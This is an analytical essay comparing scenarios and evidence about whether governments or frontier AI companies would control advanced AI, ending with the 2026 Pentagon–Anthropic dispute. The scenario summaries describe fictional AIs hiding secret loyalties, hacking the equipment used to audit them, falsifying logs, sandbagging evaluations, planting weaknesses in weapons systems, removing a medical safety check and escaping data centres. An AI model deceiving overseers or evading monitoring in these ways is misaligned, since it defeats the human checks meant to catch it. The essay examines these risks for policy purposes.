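By July 2027, OpenBrain runs hundreds of thousands of AI copies that write code better than any person. Its founder started the company to cure cancer, fix the climate and perhaps make people immortal, and he believes that superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, is close. Officials still think of AI as a powerful but ordinary technology. Their view frustrates him but leaves him free, and he expects it to change when they see the next models. They might then nationalize OpenBrain, regulate it out of existence or use its AI for their own political ends. He wants a good future for humanity and he likes being in control, and both give him reason not to let the government push him aside. Kastner cites the precedent of Robert Oppenheimer, who lost his security clearance after the government stopped needing him and he began to oppose nuclear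 proliferation.

The chief executive considers giving OpenBrain's AIs a secret loyalty, meaning a hidden aim of serving him that overrides their official instructions. He lacks the skill to do it himself, and he is afraid to ask his engineers for help with something close to treason. But Agent-3 now does most of the company's AI research, and he has a private copy that never refuses a request and keeps no record of what he says to it. The main obstacle is the company's automated monitoring, which staff set up mainly to catch spies and hackers but also to catch misbehaving AIs.

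In August the White House begins to understand how fast AI is improving. The chief executive briefs officials every week and holds off calls for oversight by warning that it would slow progress and by citing the race with China. Feeling that he is running out of time, he gives the order to make Agent-4 secretly loyal to him before deciding whether he will ever use that loyalty. He needs extra permissions to switch off parts of the monitoring, and gets them from a few submissive employees by claiming to run a secret investigation into insider threats. The company has just discovered Chinese spies, so they have little reason to doubt him. His copies of Agent-3 then tamper with the training of Agent-4, which appears to follow OpenBrain's rules but really serves him.

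Up to this point he has needed very little from the government. Lobbying buys him a few weeks without oversight, and that is enough.

### How he keeps control after the government steps in

Later in 2027 an adviser tells the president that private companies should not control superhuman AI hackers, just as they should not control nuclear weapons. The president creates the Oversight Committee by executive order. The chief executive loses his special access to the company's systems and becomes one of several voting members of the committee. Some of the other members consider seizing more power, but Agent-4 talks them out of it by exaggerating the risks.

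Early in 2028, OpenBrain is three to six months ahead of its American rivals. Agent-5 and the committee it influences urge the government to combine the country's computing power in one project. The president does this with the Defense Production Act, as in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, and officials present the merger as a partnership of equals. The rival chief executives distrust OpenBrain's leader, some of them for personal reasons, and demand that their own AIs inspect Agent-5 for hidden loyalties. The government agrees, but Agent-5 recognizes the tests, disguises its inner workings and hacks the testing equipment. The rivals don't believe the clean result, but officials attribute their doubts to envy, which is partly correct.

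The Pentagon is also wary of Agent-5 and keeps it at some distance from its weapons. It asks Agent-5 to design simpler AIs for the weapons instead, but fails to find the weaknesses that Agent-5 builds into those AIs. Agent-5 writes speeches for everyone with ambition, but writes better ones for the chief executive and his allies, and it tilts social media in his favour. A politician close to the chief executive wins the 2028 presidential election and makes him a special adviser. The chief executive then replaces the president's other advisers, one at a time, with people loyal to him.

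Formal institutions survive all this. Kastner compares the chief executive to a shogun, one of the military rulers who governed Japan in the emperor's name. When China wants to divide Earth and space into spheres of influence, its diplomats settle the terms with him before the two presidents shake hands on the deal. Congress passes a disastrous law but backs down when he urges it to.

| Decision | What each side wanted | Who held the information | What each could withhold | Who prevailed |
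|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aug 2027: more oversight now? | Some officials for, chief executive against | OpenBrain | Company: progress against China. Government: its patience | Company |
| Later in 2027: create the Oversight Committee | President: control. Chief executive: to stay in charge | Chief executive and Agent-4 | Government: legal authority. Chief executive: the truth about Agent-4 | State on paper, chief executive in fact |
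| Early 2028: merge the rivals into OpenBrain | President: a lead over China. Chief executive: no rivals | Agent-5 | President: use of the Defense Production Act | Chief executive, with the president's agreement |
| Early 2028: trust the clean audit? | Rivals: a real check. Chief executive: continued use | Agent-5 | Government: permission to use Agent-5 | Chief executive |
| Late 2028: AI in weapons | Pentagon: modern weapons at a safe distance from Agent-5 | Agent-5 | Pentagon: access. Agent-5: its designs | State on paper, chief executive in fact |

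Someone who knew only the public record would credit the state with the committee and the cautious weapons policy. In both cases the government gets the procedures it asked for, but they run on an AI system that someone else controls. "Capture" is again an awkward word for this, since one man also takes over most of the industry's companies.

The chief executive still depends on the state in early 2028, because the president shuts down his rivals. AI Futures Project suggests other ways he might have stopped them, such as outbidding them for every new chip or having Agent-5 hack their AIs, though it is unsure the hacking would work. A president who refused to merge the companies would at least have slowed him down and left other people in control of other advanced AIs.

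### What has to be true for the plan to work

Kastner first assumes that alignment will succeed, meaning that developers will manage to give AIs the goals they want. Many people at the leading companies expect this, but safety researchers there tend to be less hopeful, and Kastner thinks the assumption may well be false. If it is, the chief executive may be wrong to believe that the AIs are loyal to him. An AI that serves him would look basically identical from the outside to one that uses him and later turns on him, so he would need unreasonable confidence to go ahead, which could deter some people. And if alignment proved so hard that the government had to organize a slowdown, officials would be inside the company watching what he did.

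The plan also requires that nobody can reliably check an AI's goals. This fits poorly with the assumption that alignment is solved, since a developer who can't tell what an AI's goals are can hardly know whether they are the right ones. Kastner acknowledges the tension. One way to resolve it is to suppose that good tests exist but the company or the government fails to run them. That would be an institutional failure, which is much easier to fix than a lack of tests. If an independent party had had a working test, the rivals' audit would have exposed the plot.

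OpenBrain must also be far ahead of its competitors. If a competitor had an equally capable AI, Agent-5 might not be able to fool it, and an agency that doubted OpenBrain could use that AI instead.

Kastner leaves readers to judge how likely it is that the head of a leading AI company would want to rule. People in the industry have worried about it. In an email made public through Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman, OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever said that one of the company's goals was to avoid "an AGI dictatorship". He objected to a proposed structure that would have let the email's recipient become a dictator if he chose to. If the chief executive does not want to rule, a president or a small group could exploit the same weaknesses. A leader could also take power less secretly, by instructing the AIs to resolve unclear cases in his favour. Employees who noticed might be loyal to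 him or feel unable to object.

Kastner thinks the government could have prevented all of this, and more easily than it could prevent misalignment. It would need early transparency from the companies. Before AIs can hide their goals, it would also need a monitoring system that covers every employee and that even the chief executive can't switch off. The story therefore depends on officials securing neither before the summer of 2027.

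### Whether company leaders or heads of state are the greater danger

Kastner drew heavily on Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), in which Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar ask how one person or a small group could use AI to seize a country. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but they are rare in mature democracies because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. Even a dictator needs people to fight, administer and work for him, who might refuse. AI that could replace them would remove this check.

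The danger takes three forms. An AI workforce could be openly loyal to one leader. It could be secretly loyal, like OpenBrain's, and pass that loyalty to each generation of AIs it helps build. Or a few people could have exclusive access to AIs that are far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

Exclusive access could arise without anyone planning it. Companies already use new models internally for months before releasing them. If AI research speeds up enough, a delay of months would mean an enormous gap in ability between internal and public models. Once AIs have replaced the researchers, only a few executives might still work with the best models. They could instruct a model that is secretly loyal to them to do badly on tests so that outsiders underestimate it. When Forethought published the report in April 2025, no rule required companies to disclose publicly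 what their internal models could do.

Forethought estimates that by 2030 one AI project might have the equivalent of 5 million to 50 billion human workers. It assumes that AIs match human performance per unit of computing, and it multiplies the number of copies by almost five because an AI can work all 8,760 hours of the year, while an average American works about 1,800. The range spans a factor of 10,000, so the estimate shows little more than that the workforce could be very large.

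The report names leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the biggest risks but does not rank them overall. For secret loyalties, it considers people inside AI projects the greatest danger, because they direct the AI systems that build the next ones. A head of state is better placed to obtain open loyalty, because as commander-in-chief he can plausibly justify asking that military robots obey his orders. A project leader could get exclusive access by citing productivity, and a head of state could get it by citing national security.

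Of the five hypothetical coups that the report sketches, a head of state leads two, military officers lead one, and the director of a government AI project leads one. A company's chief executive leads the fifth. In that example, the government tries to break up his company for its monopoly power, and he has his robot workforce build tiny drones to neutralize key officials.

The director of the government project, Dr Nathan Reeves, has almost the same motive as Kastner's chief executive. He fears that the Pentagon will turn his technology into a weapon, so he makes all future systems secretly loyal to himself. Public ownership of AI does not remove the danger if one person still controls the machines that do the research.

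Forethought advises governments against merging all advanced AI work into a single project unless they need to do so to reduce other risks, because nobody outside the project would know enough to find a secret loyalty in its AI, and there would be no independent AI to compare it with. These problems count against the merger in *AI 2027*, where the president gains a say over OpenBrain but loses the rival companies that could have checked it. Forethought grants that a merger could reduce racing between companies and make models harder to steal.

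Forethought recommends instead that governments buy military AI from several independent suppliers, write contracts that let either side veto dangerous projects, and tell both main parties in the legislature what the AIs can do. A powerful leader could try to abolish these safeguards, but Forethought argues that other powerful people would have reason to defend them, and that many potential usurpers would act only if given an easy chance.

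Alignment matters less to this argument than to Kastner's. According to Forethought, someone could attempt a coup with AIs that only pretend to be loyal and might succeed for a while, until the AIs took power themselves. A reader of *AI-enabled coups* argues that a human coup attempt would make an AI takeover much easier, because the plotter would have to trust the AIs with the means of seizing power and couldn't easily use people to control them.

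### How a state could come to depend on AI companies

A government could also gradually lose the ability to refuse AI companies without anyone plotting against it, for example by coming to depend on them for tax revenue. About half of the world's income, roughly $50 trillion a year, pays for human labour. Forethought thinks a similar share might go to AI labour once AI is better than people at the vast majority of tasks. Much of the tax that governments now collect on wages would then have to come from AI companies.

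Some invented figures show how this changes the balance. Suppose a government collects $100, including $60 from wages and $5 from AI companies. If the AI industry threatened to leave, a twentieth of the budget would be at risk. If wages later bring in $15 and AI companies $50, the same threat would put half the budget at risk. But the number of companies matters as much as the total. If five companies each pay $10, any one of them can threaten only a tenth of the budget, and the other four would readily take its customers.

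According to research on oil-rich countries, governments that live on oil money instead of taxes often become less accountable to their citizens, and Forethought expects that revenue from AI could have the same effect. But a government that no longer needs its people doesn't necessarily lose control to companies. Kuwait and Venezuela both nationalized their oil industries in the 1970s. An AI company would be harder to take over in one respect, because oil stays in the ground when the managers leave, while much of the skill needed to run an AI company may leave with them.

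Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue more broadly in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they need people to take part in them. As AI takes over human labour and decision-making, that need weakens, and votes and consumer choices lose some of their force. Changes in one area reinforce changes in the others, because economic power shapes politics and culture. People could permanently lose their influence without a coup or a sudden leap in AI. The argument explains better why a state might ignore its citizens than why it would obey a company, though a company that supplied most of the labour and revenue would be well placed to gain the influence that citizens lost.

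Administration is the other form of dependence. Laine (2025), in *A History of the Future, 2025-2040*, imagines several companies competing closely, with no single one in command. In the early 2030s people still make the real strategic decisions in companies and governments, but they rely on a vast amount of AI thinking and delegate more to it as the systems improve. Most people trust the AIs because they find them almost always right. Officials in that position could still cancel a contract, but they would have to replace much of the analysis behind their own decisions, and they might need an AI to tell them whether it was safe. (The US government's conflict with Anthropic in 2026 tested how far it really depends on one supplier.)

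Depending on AI in general is less dangerous for a government than depending on one company. Forethought notes that governments often have legal powers they don't fully use because they lack staff, and cheap AI labour would let them use those powers. An antitrust office or tax authority with thousands of AI investigators could be much harder for a company to resist, provided that company doesn't supply the investigators.

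In Laine's story, the government still has some power over the companies. When Anthropic asks the State Department to pass safety findings to Chinese laboratories, the department refuses. Officials also try to stop tools that prove software correct from spreading to China, but they fail because open-source programmers are only about six months behind. The ease of copying the technology limits the state here, and the leading companies can't do much about it either.

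The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI* presents five scenarios, from a new AI winter to an intelligence explosion, and encourages policymakers to look for policies that would work in all of them. Buying AI from several suppliers does well by this standard. It costs little if progress stalls, and it preserves an alternative if a few companies come to dominate. In an intelligence explosion, it would let the government use one company's AI to check another's. An antitrust case does worse because it could take years, and by the time the government wins, the company may be too important to break up. While there are several strong companies, a government can divide its contracts among them, tax them all and decide which ones get permits to build on public land. Most of these options would be weaker if one company were far ahead of the others.

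### Force, courts and rival companies

All these accounts assume that a state would let a company become more powerful than itself. States have armies and courts and control the land the data centres stand on, and rival companies would benefit from exposing a plot. A reader of Laine's scenario predicted that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind would use robots to supplant the US government. Laine disagreed, saying that he expects politicians to be good at recognizing a serious threat to their own power and that there is one government but several competing companies. The reader replied that the American system would react too slowly because so many people in it can block a decision, and that a company might have an automated army by then.

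The president in Kastner's scenario recognizes the threat, but only after the chief executive has corrupted Agent-4, so Kastner and Laine disagree mostly about timing. Laine's confidence in politicians seems reasonable when a company is growing rich or building robots, because politicians can see that happening, but they can't see a change to an AI's goals.

Forethought replies that a coup doesn't have to defeat the whole army. In the past, a few battalions have been enough when they could keep the rest from intervening. With AI, a plotter might hack military robots or secretly manufacture his own, and strikes would matter less if machines could do the strikers' work. But most of these routes require the armed forces to have already deployed autonomous weapons widely. A military that deploys them slowly keeps its advantage, although competition with foreign rivals would push it to hurry.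 Kastner expects even a superintelligence to meet resistance if it attempted a military coup, so the chief executive in his scenario works through advisers and elections.

The quiet route in Kastner's story relies heavily on persuasion in the last year, and persuasion may not be enough. A reader of the story guesses, with low confidence, that manipulating social media and giving slanted advice could multiply a chief executive's odds of becoming dictator by at most ten. That would raise a 0.1% chance to about 1%, or a 1% chance to about 9%. To end up with a 50% chance, he would need about a 9% chance before any manipulation. The reader admits to knowing little about how hard it is to shift political power by such means.

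In Kastner's story, rival companies act as predicted in the objection. They suspect OpenBrain, demand an inspection and reject its result. They fail because their AIs are months behind and because officials can't distinguish a sound warning from a competitor's complaint. If the companies were equally advanced, officials would still have trouble making that distinction, but they would have better evidence.

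Courts get much less attention. Forethought recommends that they help to oversee any single national project, but in one of its examples judges give way when a president wants to automate the executive branch. In Kastner's story nobody sues, although the rivals lose their businesses and already suspect fraud. A lawsuit could force OpenBrain to hand over its records, including the logs its chief executive had altered. Sutskever's email is a small real example. It became public because Musk, who runs a competing AI company, sued OpenAI's leader. But that was years after Sutskever wrote it, and Kastner's chief executive takes only about half a year to go from corrupting Agent-4 to absorbing his rivals.

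## Scenarios in which the government directs the companies

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI safety researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, an essay about the coming decade of AI. He forecast that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would itself be running the development of superintelligence.

Aschenbrenner expected officials to react late and then move fast, as they had in early 2020, when the government seemed to ignore the coronavirus for weeks and then spent trillions of dollars on it. He thought no president would leave something as important as nuclear weapons to a startup once its power was obvious, and that private companies could not keep Chinese spies away from their models without help from intelligence agencies. He also thought a chief executive with sole command of a superintelligence might be able to overthrow the government, so he wanted it under a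 chain of command.

He expected the companies to concede a great deal to the government. He did not rule out nationalization, but thought a relationship like the Pentagon's with Boeing or Lockheed Martin was more likely. The labs and the big cloud companies would enter a joint venture with the government, and the few hundred most important researchers would move to a secure site.

He said little about whether the labs would resist. He wrote that they would merge into the national effort "voluntarily", and his quotation marks suggest that the government would make refusal unattractive, but he did not explain how. The government could offer protection against spies, and could withhold permits and electricity. The labs could withhold their researchers, and although a law can take away a company's computers, it can't make resentful scientists have good ideas.

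His deadline has not passed yet. *AI 2027* has nearly the same dates and the same fear of Chinese spies, but in it the company keeps most of what it wanted, so people who expect fast AI progress can still disagree about who will be in charge of it.

### A government that can order a shutdown

In *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), also by the AI Futures Project, the US government "reacts somewhat more competently" than in *AI 2027*. This is one of several smaller changes the story lists. Two rivals, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, are only a month behind OpenBrain, and Agent-4 fights back when people move against it.

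In the early summer of 2027, a hospital network has NeuroMorph's AI update the software behind its medication dispensers, and the AI removes a rarely used safety check to make the program faster. Four intensive-care patients die, and the logs show that the AI knew about the danger. The White House then puts more federal staff into oversight posts at all three companies. Congress requires the companies to give the Department of Energy the weights of their best models for national-security tests, and spends $1.5 billion on research into understanding and controlling AI. In *AI 2027*, by contrast, officials have to rely much more on OpenBrain's briefings.

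In October someone leaks the memo about Agent-4's deception, as in the original story. This time the president orders that Agent-4 and Elaris's model, Elara-3, test each other under the department's supervision, and both companies must hand over their models' complete memories and output logs. He can do this because a second company has a model of similar ability. The results are still ambiguous, because Agent-4 has tampered with its logs and is good at making Elara-3 look suspicious.

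The president then orders OpenBrain to shut down every running copy of Agent-4, although America could lose the race with China as a result. The stated reason is that a misaligned AI would beat both countries. The president can also fall back on Elara-3, which presumably makes the order easier to give. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, similar doubts lead to a few quick fixes instead.

In November he uses the Defense Production Act to sell most of the computing power of OpenBrain, the leading company, to Elaris. In *AI 2027*, the same law enriches the leading company. The combined company spends a fifth of its computing power on alignment and control, compared with 3% at OpenBrain in the summer. In December Washington makes its last big decision, accepting a treaty that switches off about 90% of the world's AI computing power for several months.

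| Decision | What each side wanted | Who held the information | What each could withhold | Who prevailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2027: military and intelligence staff in the labs | Government: no more thefts. Companies: speed | Companies on their models, agencies on spies | Government: contracts. Companies: cooperation | State |
| Summer: give model weights to the Department of Energy | Congress: independent tests. Companies: no stated view | Companies | Congress: research money. Companies: the weights, until the law passed | State |
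| Oct: merge NeuroMorph and Elaris | Both companies: to catch OpenBrain. Government: no stated view | Companies | Government: its approval | Companies |
| Oct: mutual testing | President: evidence. OpenBrain: no stated view | The two AIs | President: permission to operate. OpenBrain: its logs | State |
| Oct: shut down Agent-4 | Officials divided; OpenBrain presumably opposed | The two AIs | President: permission. OpenBrain: the best model | State |
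| Nov: who gets the computing power | President: one strong project. Elaris: to beat OpenBrain | Elaris, for the most part | President: use of the Defense Production Act | State, to Elaris's benefit |
| Dec: accept the treaty | Officials: tempted to refuse. Elara-3: to accept | Elara-3 | Elara-3: its advice | Neither (Elara-3 persuaded the officials) |

The state wins far more often than in *AI 2027*, and it imposes two measures that OpenBrain would surely dislike. But OpenBrain never refuses anything. It doesn't sue over the sale of its computers, and its employees, who saved their chief executive's job in the earlier story, don't protest. The conflict is between officials and a hostile AI, so the story shows a government making better decisions but not how it would overcome a company that refused to comply.

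AI Futures Project says officials improve because the companies compete. Companies racing each other for customers release powerful agents sooner. The public loses jobs and sees people die, and by the time the memo leaks, voters and officials are ready for strong measures. One reader doubts this, writing that human attackers kill people all the time and the news moves on. He guesses that it would take about 10,000 deaths to change policy, and that the change would probably be for the worse. He thinks the government might act only after frightened company heads had captured it and forced it to.

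The government also continues to depend on a company after its style of governing changes. Congress pays for tests, but the AIs design and run them, and human scientists can't interpret the results with confidence. By December, Elara-3 is negotiating with the hostile AIs and reporting their offers to the White House. This works because the author wrote Elara-3 as honest, and he says he is more optimistic about alignment than the rest of the team.

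### What Plan A asks of the companies

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, better known as Plan A, in July 2026. In it, the president makes a deal with China to slow AI development, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

Plan A has the same year-by-year form as *AI 2027*, but it recommends a course of action rather than forecasting that presidents will take charge. Kokotajlo explains in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* that the team wants its main proposals adopted, and that nearly everything else is a prediction of what would follow if governments did so. For example, foreigners get a smaller share of the wealth from AI than Americans do, which he considers likely, though he would prefer equal shares in the long run. The team puts the chance of something like Plan A happening at 5% to 20%, and Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15%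 risk of total catastrophe even if it does.

The companies would have to give up most of their secrets. Kokotajlo told Axios that they should be open about "everything but the model weights", so that outsiders can check their work. They would publish their training methods and what goes on in their research data centres, while the data centres that serve customers would stay private. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* says every frontier company has to open-source its algorithms. This would let competitors catch up, which is one of the plan's aims. It could easily be the most damaging demand in the plan for a company whose main asset is a lead of a few months.

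They would also lose control over how fast they work. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), written by Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the plan's text, describes the arrangement. OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and the others continue to train and sell models, in data centres that both governments monitor and under a ceiling on ability that both raise at the same time. Training stops altogether for about six months in 2029 while inspectors set up their equipment, and development pauses again in the 2030s. New data centres would come with a means of destroying them in case the deal collapsed. One suggestion is that America build in Mongolia and China in Canada, where a rival could wreck the machines without starting a war. (Investors might have views on that.)

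Plan A aims to avoid the single national project that Aschenbrenner wanted. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that if all the leading companies are in one country, its government could nationalize them and leave one man in control of all the AIs. He therefore wants more companies to reach the frontier and each country to regulate its own. He also worries that regulators are few, may lack expertise and could be bought or captured. Publication would let outside scientists see the training, so they could catch what the regulators miss and notice if the government punished a company it disliked for something it let others do.

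The government's strongest means of enforcement is its control over chips. Only a few companies design advanced AI chips and only a few factories make them, so the two governments can require them to sell only to licensed customers. Astral Codex Ten reports that the team thinks officials could trace 98.5% of existing chips from the size of the data centres and manufacturers' sales records. The monitoring equipment would add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of a new data centre. Officials can refuse chips to a developer without understanding its models, so they could still use this power if they knew little about what the labs were doing.

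### Why the president would act

Plan A gives a much weaker explanation of why a president would use that power against companies that oppose him. In the scenario, Congress passes an AI transparency act in 2027, but the act does not change the race. By 2028 the AI companies are so large that AI dominates the presidential election. They may be spending more on data centres than the country spends on its military. Candidates debate options from full speed ahead to a complete shutdown. The scenario leaves open who wins, but the winner does what he or she campaigned for. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the scenario "just sort of assumes the government does what we recommend".

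Alexander calls this making America wise "by narrative fiat". China has to behave believably, and he says the team worked hard to justify its consent. His explanation is that China is losing the race and would welcome an enforced tie. He doesn't explain OpenAI's or Google's motives in the same way, apart from the hope that AI will create enough wealth to satisfy everyone. Plan A therefore mostly assumes that the American companies will go along, while it treats China as an opponent who must be won over.

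The election could fill part of this gap. A president who won on a promise to slow AI down has something to lose by giving in to donors. A commenter on AI Futures Project's announcement thinks an election would instead push politicians toward taking over the companies. He argues that politicians competing over an unpopular industry look for the simplest answer, and a takeover is simpler than a treaty with China. He cites the Defense Production Act and past nationalizations, and finds it odd that the plan's many options do not include a takeover. He may overestimate the Act, but he is probably right that frightened voters won't ask for whitelisted data centres.

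There is also some evidence that public concern is not enough. In May 2026 President Trump backed out of signing an executive order on AI that many people in Washington had thought was certain. Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026) attributes this to industry pressure, although polls consistently found that most Americans, including most Republicans, were afraid of what AI would do to jobs. There was no presidential election or disaster to focus attention on the issue, but the reversal still shows how late a president can change his mind. A president who had campaigned on Plan A would face the same industry pressure.

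Kokotajlo now thinks the US should regulate its own companies before asking China to match it, because China would take the offer more seriously and because negotiations could drag on while the technology advanced. This is probably better diplomacy, but it makes the president's domestic problem harder. A treaty would let him answer the companies' argument that rules at home would give China the lead, but if he regulates first, he has to defeat that argument while it is still partly true. Kokotajlo replies that many voters want regulation whatever China does, and that talks with China could begin at the same time.

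Kokotajlo has been encouraged by events since the plan came out. About 1,000 employees of AI companies signed a petition asking that the government be able to slow AI development and coordinate the slowdown with other countries, and he says that OpenAI and Anthropic more or less endorsed it. However, a company gives up far less by supporting such a power in general than it would by publishing its algorithms, and Kokotajlo considers full research transparency probably the least likely part of the plan.

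### What happens when people play the parts

The AI Futures Project has run about a hundred tabletop exercises, in which players take roles such as the president, a company's chief executive or the AIs. A game lasts six or seven turns and covers about a year. About 25 of these games informed *AI 2027*. Some games start from the situation in that story, and others start with an American president and a Chinese leader who have informally agreed to try something like Plan A.

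In the games that begin without a deal, Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours, the president and the American companies usually struggle for power. The public gets very angry but achieves little. Presidents often let the situation get out of control until one alarming incident, such as an AI escaping from its data centre, leads them to order everything shut down. By then it is usually too late. In one game, the AIs of several companies warned that they could not safely build their successors, and the people playing the chief executives told them to go faster because a competitor might win.

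Kokotajlo gives rough numbers for some endings but does not say how often the president beat the companies or who the players were. In about four games, countries agreed to shut down most AI computing power while a rogue AI hid on scattered laptops and one or both big powers cheated with smuggled chips. A state that directs its companies can evidently produce a bad result too. In at least one game, the AIs did what people wanted, and the American president used them to make himself dictator and then split the world with China's leader.

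The games that start with an agreement go much better on average, though not always well. In roughly two of them, governments restricted computing power without seeing what the companies did with the rest, and learned little about alignment. A new administration then removed the limits and raced ahead, which ended in disaster. This suggests a president's authority over companies might last only until the next election.

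Intelligence Rising is another such game, in which teams play governments and AI companies. Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and two colleagues drew lessons from 43 sessions over four years in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024). They report that players repeatedly struggled to reconcile corporate and national interests, that international agreements often emerged but proved fragile, and that sudden crises could change the course of a game. These findings are patterns that facilitators noticed rather than counts of who took control.

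Such games are good for finding moves that a lone writer would miss. Kokotajlo found the ending of the competing-AIs story too fast and too optimistic, but he took it seriously because upheaval followed by a grand treaty happens quite often in his exercises. Games can also show how a starting assumption affects the outcome. For example, results were better after an initial deal.

The games are a poor guide to real-world probabilities. If they had been independent samples from a fixed process, the four in a hundred that ended with the hidden AI would put the true rate between about 1% and 10%. But that would be the rate among games with these organizers, these rules and the sort of people who accept the invitation. Playing a thousand more would narrow the range but wouldn't bring it closer to the real-world probability.

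The struggle between president and companies is especially hard to simulate in a game. Someone playing the president faces no pressure from donors or former colleagues. When that player orders the seizure of a company's computers, the facilitator has to decide whether the order works. If the facilitator lets it take effect on the same turn, the state will look strong in every session, and the result will reflect that ruling more than anything the players learned. A game in which no one plays a judge also leaves out the company's best defence, which is to challenge the order in court.

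### Fear, legal power and companies that want rules

A shock is the most plausible way for a government to take charge of the companies. Both the scenarios and the games support this view, though the same group produced most of them. A president who at first had to weigh a vague danger against the industry's definite objections must, after a shock, explain to the public why he did nothing. Aschenbrenner's example of the pandemic is apt, because within a few weeks governments adopted measures that almost nobody had proposed the month before.

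The government would already have legal means to act when that happened. It could start with its contracts and with export licences for chips. Requiring companies to publish their algorithms would be legally harder. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about pesticide data, the Supreme Court held that trade secrets are property, so the government might have to compensate a company for disclosing data it had promised to keep secret. The Court did not require compensation for data that a company submitted after the law had warned that officials might disclose it. Congress might therefore do better to make publication a condition of future AI licences than to order companies to reveal what they already had.

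Some companies might want the government to step in. Suppose three labs each believe that a slower pace would be safer. A lab that slows down alone loses half its customers, but if all three slow down, each loses a tenth of its revenue. None will slow down alone, but each might accept an order that also binds the others, and would sincerely oppose one that didn't. The trailing labs have an extra reason to want an order, because it may bring down the leader, which is how Elaris gains OpenBrain's computers. An order like that benefits one company as well as the government, so officials should ask who suggested it.

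### Lack of expertise and time

Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that fear does not make a government able to do whatever the situation requires. A state's abilities are specific to particular tasks, and winning an election on AI would not by itself provide any inspectors. In his view, the United States has strong courts, capital markets and private experts but is much less able than China to direct companies quickly, and Plan A treats each country as if it had the strengths of both.

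The timetable supports his argument. According to Astral Codex Ten, the technology for monitoring data centres would take one to two years to get ready, but Plan A allows only about six months in 2029 to set it up. If that halt ran from January, when the new president takes office, to July, somebody would have to start work between July 2027 and July 2028, before the election that is supposed to produce the mandate. Private groups have already begun, with grants that Alexander recommended. But the Pentagon normally starts planning a budget about two years before it can spend the money. Emergency contracts are faster, but they still require someone in government to know what to buy.

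*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical essay, argues that Plan A also lacks rules for making decisions. Kokotajlo partly concedes this. He expects countries to see each other's research and then argue, threaten and bargain case by case, at least at first. That would give companies many chances to influence the outcome. Each time the two governments considered raising the limit on AI capabilities, American officials would need to know what the next models could do, and the people best placed to tell them would work for companies that wanted the limit raised. Kokotajlo thinks the most likely way for Plan A to fail is that regulators wrongly approve a dangerous AI, probably early on, before they have learned the job.

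The government needs much less help to stop a company than to direct one. A modest staff and some engineers are enough to withhold chips or order a data centre to shut down. Judging whether Elara-3 is safer than Agent-4, or building a better model after breaking up OpenBrain, takes people who have trained such systems, and most of them work at the labs. In the competing-AIs story, the president takes OpenBrain's computers away and has them sold to Elaris, whose model looks more trustworthy, so a company still builds the next model.

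## The government's use of power over Anthropic in 2026

Unlike the fictional OpenBrain, which obeys the president's order to shut down a model, Anthropic refused a demand from the Pentagon in February 2026 and accepted the consequences. The resulting dispute is the best evidence so far of what the US government can do to a frontier company that won't cooperate, and much of it is on the public record because of two lawsuits.

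### The Pentagon's demand and Anthropic's two exceptions

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. Judge Rita Lin recounts this history, most of it undisputed, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic got its Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Defence staff used Claude Gov, a version for national-security customers with looser rules than the commercial one. Permitted uses included analysing foreign intelligence and carrying out offensive cyber operations, but the rules had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a person making the decision.

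These exclusions existed only in the contract, so Anthropic had to trust the Pentagon to follow them. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do, and it could not alter or switch off a model once the Pentagon had installed it. If an official had broken the rules, the company might never have found out. Labs usually know things that officials don't, but here the Pentagon knew more than Anthropic about how Claude was being used.

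In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two exclusions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended them by arguing that existing surveillance law was not written for what AI makes possible and that Claude was not yet reliable enough to run weapons by itself. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth instructed his department to write "any lawful use" into every AI contract, which left his negotiators little room for an exception.

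The Pentagon reasonably argued that Congress and the courts already limit what the military may do, and that a supplier that adds its own limits gains a say over operations that no voter gave it. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, recalled Anthropic's leaders saying at a December meeting that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception. A commander can hardly pause a battle to make that call. Amodei accepted that the government makes military decisions and said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation, but he did not accept that a use is safe because it is legal.

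### From ultimatum to ban in three days

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said he had many other vendors and that none would ever hold a veto over his department. Anthropic had until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree to all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

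The two threats contradict each other, because one implies that Claude is too dangerous to use and the other that it is too important to do without. Hegseth never had to show that the Act could do what he wanted. The limits on Claude Gov were mostly contractual, so an order might not have required Anthropic to retrain the model, but it would still have required Anthropic to sell on terms it had rejected.

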